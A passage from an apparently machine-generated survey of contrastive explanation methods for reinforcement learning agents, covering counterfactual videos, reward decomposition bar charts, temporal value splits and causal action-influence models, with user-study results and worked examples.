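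The researchers trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent got 3, 1 and 8 for these, and another got 5, 8 and 1. For each agent, participants watched four situations and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. This is a form of goal identification, where people try to work out what reward an agent learned from.

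For the first study, the researchers recruited 147 people and analysed the answers of 115, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. Each person saw only one type of explanation. The second study had 50 recruits, of whom 49 remained, and each of them saw three types. One alternative to COViz was reward decomposition, which used bar charts to split the Q-values by type of reward. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

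| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent's behaviour only | 0.31 | not included |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz with reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the combination than with either method alone, while COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly. Everyone in the second study saw the combination last, so practice may have improved their results, but it cannot explain the same finding in the first study. The two methods probably work well together because the video shows what happens on each path and the bars show how much the agent values it.

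It is less clear how much COViz achieves alone. Amitai and colleagues write that both methods beat guessing, but COViz's score of 0.42 would be worse than guessing if participants had only two possible answers. In an earlier version of the experiments, which Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) describe in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. If the later studies kept this option, guessing would score about 0.33, slightly below COViz.

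The participants' preferences did not match their performance. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked COViz first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last, although participants gave the most correct answers with the combination. One participant found it too confusing. In the first study, participants who saw only plain clips had the lowest score and the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Researchers who asked only for preferences, as in the pilot with the grid, could have picked a less effective explanation.

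COViz also doesn't compare two full strategies. The agent departs from its policy for only one action, which it can often undo straight away. When Amitai and colleagues picked situations by the gap in Q-values, the car tended to return to its original path, so the two videos were almost identical. They switched to picking situations where the two paths ended in states of very different value. The delivery robot would have the same problem. If someone forces it one step onto the bridge in high wind, its tree may send it back to the road. To show what would happen if the robot crossed, the simulation has to keep it on the bridge, as the foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues can.

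### Where two policies disagree

The foil can also be another agent's policy, for instance when someone is choosing between two self-driving cars. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents an algorithm for this called DISAGREEMENTS, on which COViz builds. One agent leads, and in every state the algorithm checks what the other agent would do. If the actions differ, the algorithm lets the other agent follow its own policy for a few steps, records where it ends up, and returns it to the state where they differed. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which states are visited.

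Many disagreements are unimportant. Two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how much the end states differ in value after $h$ steps:

$$\text{importance} = \left|\, V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h}) \,\right|$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states that the leader and the other agent reach. $V$ is computed by rescaling both agents' estimates of a state's value to make them comparable, then adding them. The video shows the five highest-ranking disagreements that do not overlap too much.

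Amitai and Amir first tested these videos on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two agents at Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The pairs were drawn from three agents, which averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. The study compared the videos with an existing method that selects important moments for each agent separately. People who saw the disagreements chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs. Those who saw separate summaries often underrated the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs in a way that looked indecisive.

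A second experiment, in which 45 people judged what highway-driving agents prioritized, had mixed results. Participants did significantly better with the disagreement videos in one comparison, but mostly because the separate summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. They did slightly worse with the disagreement videos in another comparison, because the clips showed a car speeding along an empty lane, which made keeping its distance look like a lower priority. A few clips can easily give a false impression of a policy, however an algorithm selects them.

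Yao and colleagues describe in words the regions of states where the two policies disagree. They count a state only if the policies are likely to take different actions there and those actions lead to different next states, and they train a rule-based classifier to summarise these states. They object that van der Waa and colleagues' explanations list every state that appears on one path but not the other, and focus on immediate outcomes. Yao and colleagues also let users choose which long-term outcomes to compare, including ones the reward does not measure. For example, a doctor could ask how a policy for treating low blood pressure affects a patient's mobility.

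If both policies are small decision trees, a reader can find all the disagreements exactly by overlaying their regions and comparing the actions in each one. But this does not show which disagreements matter, since that depends on what happens afterwards.

### Explaining a pattern of behaviour

Sometimes people want an explanation for a pattern across many decisions rather than for any single one. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to one query in ten. The song may be a good choice each time, but the operators want to know why the service plays it so often.

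Rachum and colleagues propose to make such a pattern measurable before trying to explain it. A behaviour measure $m(\pi)$ assigns a number to a policy, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The measure can include a foil. For example,

$$m(\pi) = \pi(a_P \mid o) - \pi(a_Q \mid o)$$

is the probability of action $a_P$ minus that of action $a_Q$, given the observation $o$. If $a_P$ is overtaking and $a_Q$ is staying in lane, "why does the car overtake rather than stay in its lane?" becomes "why is this number high?" Researchers could then look for the training experiences that raised the number, the features of the situation that contribute to it, or the smallest change to the policy that would lower it. Rachum and colleagues explain how to adapt an existing method for each of these, but they have not implemented any of the adaptations or tested them on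 people.

To track one behaviour, the researchers picked six highway situations in which an agent's action led to a crash within two steps, and measured how likely the agent was to take these actions as training went on. Early in training, the agent learned to survive by slowing down and keeping right. Later it learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. The researchers could find this reason in a breakdown of the agent's rewards, without any new method.

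A behaviour measure depends only on what the policy does in a chosen set of situations, so it can be computed without simulating the environment. For a traced policy this is easy: run each situation through the tree and count the actions. The search for influential training experiences is harder to apply to a tree, because it requires a policy whose behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters, and a tree's behaviour does not.

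The choice of situations can distort the result. A measure of overtaking that uses situations where the agent is 20 metres behind another car would give a low score to an agent that overtakes at 10 metres. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, so one observation can't capture it. And since the measure does not include consequences, it can be used to show that an agent prefers one action to another, but not what the other action would have led to.

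### When the simulation is wrong

An explanation that simulates the foil is only as reliable as the simulation. Researchers tested COViz and DISAGREEMENTS on simulated tasks that they could rewind and replay, so the experiments do not show how well the methods work with an inaccurate model. A model learned from the agent's experience will probably be least accurate along the foil's route, because a trained agent rarely goes there.

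Small errors can reverse the answer. If the hospital robot's transition model puts the risk of getting stuck at one in ten instead of three in ten, the straight route appears to be worth 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29. That is more than the detour's 6.56, so the robot's correct decision looks like a mistake.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, points out that model errors need not change how actions rank if they are the same for every action. If the model adds the same unnecessary delay to both routes, the difference between them stays the same. The paper also describes earlier work that infers the chance events behind an observed run and replays the alternative policy under the same events. This makes the comparison less noisy but requires a correct causal simulator. Researchers who have only recorded data can follow Yao and colleagues, who estimate a new policy's outcomes from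 data on the old one and report confidence intervals, so users can see when there is too little evidence to say which policy is better.

A foil that does better than the agent's choice may also reveal a real mistake by the agent. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) gives an example from Acrobot, a task where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. A standard method selected one of the agent's runs to explain, and several simulated alternatives to it reached the goal faster. The paper treats this as a confusing or incorrect explanation and recommends a different selection method, which picked a run where every alternative was worse. The second run demonstrates good behaviour more clearly, but an engineer would want to know about the faster alternatives, and choosing only runs without them would hide the agent's mistakes.

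### Concepts that leave out the reason

The translation into concepts can only include outcomes the developer thought to list. In world A of the bridge example, the robot avoided the bridge because of the expected damage. If the developer's list contains delay but not damage, the explanation will show that the bridge was quicker but give no reason for avoiding it.

Concepts can also be too coarse. Van der Waa and colleagues' outcome function takes the concepts and the action as input, not the full state. If the concept is "next to a trap" and does not include the side, the function cannot be used to predict whether moving right leads into the trap. Videos avoid this problem, but viewers must work out for themselves what matters, and videos only suit tasks that people can follow by watching.

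### Choosing the foil

Amitai and colleagues assume that the agent's second-best action is usually the most informative foil for non-experts, but the user may have expected a different action. If the hospital robot's second-best action had been to wait, the nurse would have learned nothing about the straight route from a video of it waiting. A robot that runs on a decision tree may not have a second-best action unless someone estimates Q-values for it. COViz can instead use an action the user selects, though the studies did not test this. If users do not name a foil, a system could predict it from a model of what they know, as *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) suggests.

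Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows that naming a foil can make an explanation much shorter. BDI agents follow programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, rather than learning by trial and error. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why?" contains six factors. If the user asks why it did not fetch a colleague's card, the answer contains only two, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use it. If the user implies a contrast without naming the foil, the method includes every factor that matters for at least one possible foil, so the answer gets longer again. In a test with people, Winikoff found some evidence that they preferred contrastive answers and trusted the system more with them. In some situations, giving a full explanation was worse than giving none.

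Users may also have a foil in mind that is hard to express as a list of actions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn a question in everyday words into a scenario that a computer can simulate. The user can ask what would happen if the agent held a certain action for a while, behaved more conservatively, or followed a different rule. For a different rule, one language model writes the foil policy as a program and another checks whether it does what the user asked. The system picked the right type of explanation for 96.7 per cent of test questions about a simulated set of four water tanks. However, it also needs a simulator, which Kim and colleagues admit may not exist in practice.

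The translation can still miss the user's meaning. The system translates "conservative" into more gradual changes in the agent's actions, but a plant operator might mean keeping the water well below the rim. If the foil is a short program, the operator or an engineer can trace it as they would the agent's own policy and check that it matches the strategy the operator had in mind before relying on the comparison.

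## Breaking the reward into parts to show what a choice traded off

Simulating the foil shows where the rejected course leads, but not how much each consequence counted in the agent's choice. Reward decomposition shows this by splitting the reward, and with it the action value, into named parts that sum to the total. In the bridge example, the parts were delay and damage.

### From parts of a reward to parts of a value

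Designers often build a reward out of several terms. A delivery robot might lose points for delay, for bumping into people and for draining its battery. In ordinary training the agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition it receives each term separately, under its own name. If $C$ is the set of names and $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$, then

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$$

The return is a discounted sum of rewards, so it makes no difference whether one adds up the types at each step first or adds up each type over time first. The expected value of a sum is also the sum of the expected values, even if the parts depend on each other. Together these two facts give

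$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \sum_{c \in C} r_{c,t+i}\right] = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{c,t+i}\right] = \sum_{c \in C} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

where both expectations assume that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. Every part refers to the same policy $\pi$. The value for damage is the damage to expect from the robot as it actually behaves, not from a robot that does nothing but avoid damage.

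Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions by subtracting their values part by part:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

They call the list of these differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. A positive bar favors $a_1$ and a negative bar favors $a_2$. The explanation is contrastive because anything the two actions have in common cancels out.

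### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

A reward with many types produces many bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to show that $a_1$ beats $a_2$. It starts from the total disadvantage of $a_1$:

$$d = \sum_{c:\ \Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive half of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than $d$. The negative half shows why all of those advantages are necessary. To find it, one takes the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member, which is called $v$:

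$$v = \sum_{c \in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \; - \min_{c \in \mathrm{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size is greater than $v$.

Suppose the hospital robot had four types of reward. Compared with the straight route, the detour is better by 3 for getting stuck and by 2 for collisions, but worse by 3 for delay and by 1 for battery use. The total disadvantage $d$ is 4. Neither advantage exceeds 4 alone, so MSX⁺ contains both, with a sum of 5. Without the smaller advantage, the sum $v$ is 3. The disadvantages in MSX⁻ must add up to more than $v$, and delay alone only equals it, so MSX⁻ also includes battery use. The minimal explanation therefore contains all four reasons and is no shorter than the full list.

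This is partly a quirk of the definition. If delay were the only disadvantage, the detour's advantage on getting stuck would only equal it, so the robot would already need the advantage on collisions to prefer the detour. If the definition required a size of at least $v$, it would leave out battery use.

The method works better when one reason dominates. If the detour's advantage in avoiding getting stuck were 6 instead of 3, it alone would outweigh all the disadvantages. Then $v$ would be 0, and delay would be enough for the negative half of the explanation. The nurse would hear that the detour is slower but much less likely to leave the robot stuck.

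*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, an earlier paper from the same group (Erwig, Fern and colleagues), counts how many advantages such explanations need. Its agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike, with nine reward types, one for lightning and one for each place where fruit grows. For most pairs of actions, a single advantage was enough to outweigh all the disadvantages. In one state, moving right was better than moving left because an advantage of 0.14 from one piece of fruit exceeded the combined disadvantages of about 0.12. An engineer who wants to change the reward will still need the full list, because a term too small to appear in the short explanation may matter once its weight changes.

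### What the parts revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried their method on Lunar Lander, with eight types of reward. Four were the crash penalty, the landing bonus and separate penalties for main-engine and side-engine fuel use. The other four were shaping rewards, which guide the agent during training. These were based on the lander's angle, speed, distance from the pad and leg contact with the ground.

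In a typical state near the pad, the agent fired the main engine mostly because of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The crash penalty hardly counted, there or at most other decision points. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the agent to act mostly to avoid crashing. A trace would not have shown this, because a test on speed followed by "fire the main engine" fits either explanation.

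The bars can also show whether a shaping reward is harmless. With exact values, a shaping reward of the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless has no bar, because it cancels out in the subtraction. If a shaping reward has a large bar, it is influencing the choice, and the designer should check that this is intended.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also used this method to find a bug that a single total would have hidden. Some of their agents had large positive values for reward types that can only be penalties, such as the one for high speed. The optimizer, which adjusts the network's numbers, had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them.

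### Which policy the values describe

The parts always add up to the total that the agent uses to choose, but they may still be wrong as predictions. This depends on how the agent learns them. All three methods that Juozapaitis and colleagues compared adjust each part towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. They differ in which next action $a'$ they assume:

| Method | Next action $a'$ | What the parts predict |
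|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture (HRA) | the best action for type $c$ alone | a separate future for each type, which may be impossible to combine |
| Decomposed SARSA | the action the agent takes while it is still exploring | the rewards of the exploring agent |
| Decomposed Q-learning | the action with the highest total value | the rewards of the finished agent |

In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode, but the agent kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would fetch some gold after hitting the wall, and its value for treasure as if it would take the treasure. Each was possible separately, so hitting the wall received credit for both. An explanation based on these values correctly shows why the agent moved into the wall, but it also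 wrongly implies that the agent will collect gold.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that decomposed Q-learning converges to the correct value for each part of the reward if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world their network's values came very close to the exact ones.

This is easier to get right for a finished decision tree. Its policy no longer changes, so $a'$ is the action the tree gives for the next state. An engineer still needs data on what happens after the rejected actions, which the tree never takes.

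### An experiment with a tank game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack one of four quadrants of a map at each decision point. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The reward has six types, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

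Participants were in four groups. The control group saw only the game and the agent's actions. A second group also saw reward bars for each possible action, a third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values, and a fourth also saw both. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its action and any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored.

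Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005). When the groups were pooled, participants who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did significantly better than those who had not (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .0858). The bars therefore probably helped, but the study does not show that they are enough without the maps.

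Some of the improvement may come from the instructions. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. But the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so those 36 may have been repeating what they had heard.

No group's predictions improved during the session. At three decision points, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. Participants in the control group could get this right with a simple guess, while some of those with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

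Reward bars also did not help people predict the agent when it did something unexpected. At one decision point, it attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues think these participants needed the saliency maps to learn how much the tank's own health mattered. Anyone who could trace the policy exactly would have predicted all 14 actions.

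### Penalties that never came

The trained agent's values contained a mistake. The tank appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option, yet its values for damage to friends were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, as if it would soon start shooting at its own side. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only eight of the 124 participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen reward bars.

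The cause was SARSA, the learning method in the middle row of the table above. During training, the agent took some actions at random to find out what they led to, and towards the end it still did this one time in ten. Some of these random actions hit friends. SARSA learns the value of behaving this way, including the random attacks. After training, the agent no longer acted at random, but its learned values still included the reward lost to those attacks.

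An example with made-up numbers shows how large this loss can be. Suppose every map contains three enemies and one friend, and attacking the friend loses 100 points. If one action in ten is random and one random action in four hits the friend, the exploring agent loses an average of 2.5 points per decision that the finished agent would not. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the loss over all later decisions is 2.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 22.5 points.

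These imaginary losses make survival look worse than it is, because a destroyed tank cannot hit any more friends. One participant noticed this and wrote that the agent had come to assign a positive value to its own destruction.

Tracing the policy would not reveal the mistake. An exact decision tree of the tank's policy would lead to an enemy whenever one was available, which is what the designers wanted. If the imaginary loss is the same for all the targets, it cancels out when the agent compares them and does not affect the tree. If the loss is smaller for a dangerous target, because the tank is likely to die there, it may change the agent's choice. The tree would then show the changed choice but not the reason for it, and a reader might suppose that dangerous enemies are worth more points.

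The total values would not reveal it either, since they mix the imaginary losses with everything else. If the values are split into parts, an engineer can run the finished policy, add up the actual penalties for damaging friends, and compare the result with the prediction. This is worth doing even if the agent behaves well, because developers may reuse the values, as VIPER does when it trains a decision tree.

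### Identifying what an agent prefers

Anderson and colleagues asked people to describe an agent and predict its behavior. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. They ran one study on highway driving, with 127 participants after screening, and one on Ms. Pac-Man, with 159. The driving agents had the same three types of reward as the agents in the COViz studies. The Ms. Pac-Man agents preferred normal pills, power pills or edible blue ghosts.

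Half of the conditions included reward bars. The researchers also varied which situations people saw. Some saw a policy summary made by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks states where the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward. Others saw situations picked at random from the agent's runs.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. Policy summaries helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only people who had no reward bars. Adding summaries to reward bars brought no significant improvement overall, though it may have helped when two preferences were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw both were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people who saw reward bars with random situations. However, the margins of error overlap widely.

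This is better evidence for reward bars than the tank game provides, though the task suited the bars unusually well. People had to compare two types of reward, and the chart had a labelled bar for each. Septon and colleagues suggest that this may be why the choice of situations made so little difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display.

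The agents also learned their values with HRA, the method that drove an agent into a wall in the grid world. As Septon and colleagues argue, the bars are faithful because the agent uses these values to choose its actions. But the values may still poorly predict the rewards that the agent will collect. The studies show that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars, which is different from learning what will happen to the agent.

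### Splitting the value by time

Breaking the reward into named parts doesn't help when it has only one part. The hospital robot from the earlier example earns a reward only for delivering its parcel, so a chart of reward by type would have a single bar for each route, 6.56 for the detour and 5.67 for the straight route. The chart would show the nurse that the detour is better, but not why.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the value by time instead. Their agent predicts the reward at each of the next $N$ steps and puts everything later into one final number:

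$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma^i r_{t+i}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\right]$$

For the hospital robot, the straight route has a value of 5.67 on the third step and the detour has 6.56 on the fifth. Dividing each value by its step's discount gives expected rewards of 7 and 10. A delivery always earns 10, so the straight route succeeds seven times in ten and the detour succeeds every time. Splitting the value by time lets the nurse see both the delay and the risk.

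Towers and colleagues use the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth one point each, one after another, or up to a chest worth four points. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down is worth 3.52 and flying up is worth 3.26:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

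Both routes earn four points, so the drone flies down only because that route earns them sooner. The two totals don't show this, because many sequences of points add up to the same number.

To learn the sequence, the network needs one output for each step and one for everything later. It is trained so that the reward it predicts for five steps from now matches the reward it predicts for four steps ahead after the agent has moved. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way, and the new agents scored about as well as the old ones. However, the explanations describe the new agents, which may choose different actions from the old ones in some states.

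In a comparison from the submarine game Seaquest, firing brought a reward sooner and doing nothing brought it a little later. After that, the predictions for the two actions were practically the same, so the choice made almost no difference in the long run.

People can learn little about an agent's goal from the timing of its expected rewards alone. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people summaries of the rewards that Ms. Pac-Man agents expected over the next 40 steps. People picked the right goal from four options 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They did well only with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals they were close to chance, because a series of positive numbers could come from eating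 dots, hunting ghosts or staying alive.

Towers and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of split in future work, so that a chart could show how much of each type of reward the agent expects at each step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the split by time to outcomes other than the total reward. It shows the expected outcomes at each step for the chosen action and an alternative, so users can see when the two start to differ.

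### Which behaviours tip the balance

Reward bars explain one choice at a time. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) instead study which patterns of behaviour serve which objective. Their agents have several objectives, and users set the weight of each. In a version of HalfCheetah, the two-legged robot has to run fast and save energy, and a user who cares equally about both sets each weight to 0.5.

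TREX records the agent's behaviour at these weights, cuts the recordings into segments of 20 steps, and groups similar segments into clusters. It then trains one policy to imitate all the segments and further policies that each leave out one cluster. If leaving out a cluster makes the robot faster but less economical, the behaviour in that cluster traded speed for economy.

These are the results for the running robot at equal weights, where higher scores are better:

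| Training data | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Without cluster 0, the robot was 34 per cent faster and saved 15 per cent less energy. This fits the videos, which show the robot taking small, slow hops in cluster 0 and long strides in the other two. (The paper's discussion reverses the effect at one point, but its table and videos agree.) Without cluster 2, the robot was slower and saved more energy.

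The policy trained on all the segments is a surrogate for the original agent, and its speed score was about 10 per cent below the original's 1,975. Differences of that size between the other policies may therefore be weak evidence about the original. The table also gives only one figure per policy, with no margin of error. Each cluster requires training another policy, which Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

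TREX shows how a newly trained agent would differ if it had never seen a certain behaviour, whereas reward bars show what the existing agent gained or lost by choosing that behaviour in a particular state. For someone with a traced policy, TREX is mainly useful for linking a pattern over many steps, such as short hops, to an objective. A single path through a tree does not show such patterns.

### What the names leave out

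Someone has to name the parts of a reward before the agent can learn a value for each. If the designer of the bridge robot had combined delay and damage into a single term called "penalty", the bars would explain no more than the total does. The reader also has to understand the names. A nurse can understand "delay", but a bar for the lander's angular shaping reward is useful mainly to an engineer.

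Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also object that reward bars show how much of each reward the agent expects, but not which features of the state led to that expectation. From a large bar for damage on the bridge, the owner cannot tell whether the agent expects damage because of the wind, the narrow lane or the heavy parcel. Lu and colleagues train a filter for each type of reward that keeps only the parts of the state needed to predict it. So far, they have tested how well an agent learns to act with these filters only in environments that already supply the rewards separately, so someone still has to define the parts.

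## Following causes from an action to the agent's goal

A reward bar for damage can show that the robot expects damage on the bridge, but not how crossing the bridge leads to it. Some methods show the steps in between by using a causal model of the task and following its arrows from an action to the rewards.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has a structural equation that computes its value from other variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it.

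In world A of the bridge example, the wind is exogenous, and the route, the delay and the damage are endogenous. The equation for the route is the robot's decision tree, which gives the road in high wind and the bridge otherwise. The equation for damage gives 0 on the road, 5 on the bridge in high wind and 1 on the bridge in low wind.

To work out what would happen if the robot crossed the bridge in high wind, we replace the equation for the route with "bridge" and recompute with the other equations unchanged. This is called an intervention. The damage is 5 and the delay is 4, so the bridge is worth −9.

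Relying on the robot's records would lead to a different answer. The robot crosses the bridge only in low wind, so the records show an average damage of 1 there and a total of −5, which looks better than the road's −7. This comparison is misleading because the wind is a confounder, a variable that affects both the route and the damage. The causal model accounts for it by including the wind in the equation for damage. The figure of 5 still needs a source, such as crossings that the robot tried during training.

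### A graph with actions on its arrows

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues adapted these models to reinforcement learning. Their action influence model attaches an action to each arrow, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it.

Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and destroying the enemy's. The agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train soldiers called marines, or attack. Barracks produce marines, and supply depots raise the limit on the size of the army. When the agent trains marines, the size of its army $A_n$ depends on the number of supply depots $S$ and barracks $B$:

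$$A_n = F_{A_n,\,\text{train}}(S, B)$$

The arrows end at the reward variables, which here are the numbers of destroyed enemy units and buildings.

The researchers draw the graph by hand, and a regression method learns the equations while the agent trains. The program stores the state before and after each action, then draws random samples from these records and uses each sample to update only the equations for its action.

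To answer a "why?" question, the system follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. This chain can be long, so the explanation keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. The first gives the immediate reason for the action, and the others give its goal.

### "Why not build barracks?"

In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it did not build barracks. At that moment it has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22.

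The system first finds the causal chain from each action to the agent's rewards. Supply depots and barracks both lead to a larger army, which leads to the same rewards, more destroyed units and buildings. The system then works out the conditions under which building barracks would have been the best choice. These match the real conditions, except that there are 3 supply depots instead of 1. Finally, it puts only the difference into a template. The resulting explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, which serve its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

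The sentence leaves out the most useful part of the calculation. A user would understand the choice much better after hearing that the agent had one supply depot and would have built barracks if it had three. The sentence does not mention barracks, and its stated goal would apply equally well to building them.

It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. Under the formal definition, the system simulates building barracks, which should increase the number of barracks. In the example, that number stays at 2, and the number of supply depots changes instead.

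### Does a policy contain possible worlds?

Madumal and colleagues are only partly right to argue that a policy alone is not enough for answers like this, because counterfactuals are about possible worlds that did not happen. As the bridge example showed, a reader can use a tree to answer counterfactual questions about the features it tests, but not about what a rejected action would have led to.

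*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that even a full model of the task is not enough to predict how one particular run would have gone if an agent had acted differently. For the hospital robot, a model with all the transition probabilities gives the straight route a seven-in-ten chance of success. But the nurse may want to know whether it would have worked this morning, which depends on chance events such as exactly where the puddles were. A structural causal model can treat these events as exogenous variables and hold them fixed while the action changes. Madumal and colleagues' system instead reads the state variables directly from the game and ignores the exogenous ones, so its answers are about what an action usually leads to.

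The claim also has an exception. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its policy alone determines an approximate transition function. The proof uses an algorithm that has the agent choose between incompatible goals. For instance, one could have a robot choose between getting across a wet floor on at least eight of ten trips and getting across on fewer than eight. A capable robot would pick the goal it is more likely to meet, so repeating the choice with different numbers would reveal the risk of failing to cross. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are worse. The algorithm can't be used on the delivery robot or the StarCraft agent, because each has one fixed goal.

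### Tests of the first model

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether their model could predict the agent's next action. A program used each equation to predict how much its variable would change, then picked the action with the largest predicted change. It correctly predicted 94.7 per cent of actions in StarCraft II but only about 57 per cent in BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged walker. The researchers attribute the low score to BipedalWalker's continuous actions, which their model cannot handle accurately.

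They then recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. One group saw only videos of the game. Another also saw an older type of explanation, which named a variable that the action was likely to increase. The other two saw causal explanations, based on either the normal graph or a more detailed one. Participants watched five clips and, except in the video-only group, could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

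| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Compared with videos only |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 | p = 0.006 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | p = 0.097 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | p = 0.930 |
| Videos only | 8.53 | |

People also scored higher with the normal causal explanations than with the relevant-variable ones (p = 0.034). When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the scores hardly changed, so people rarely chose it. The scores therefore correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 without any. Even with causal explanations, people got about a third of the predictions wrong.

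Causal explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. Participants did not rate their understanding significantly higher either, although their predictions were better.

### Adding a decision tree and a next step

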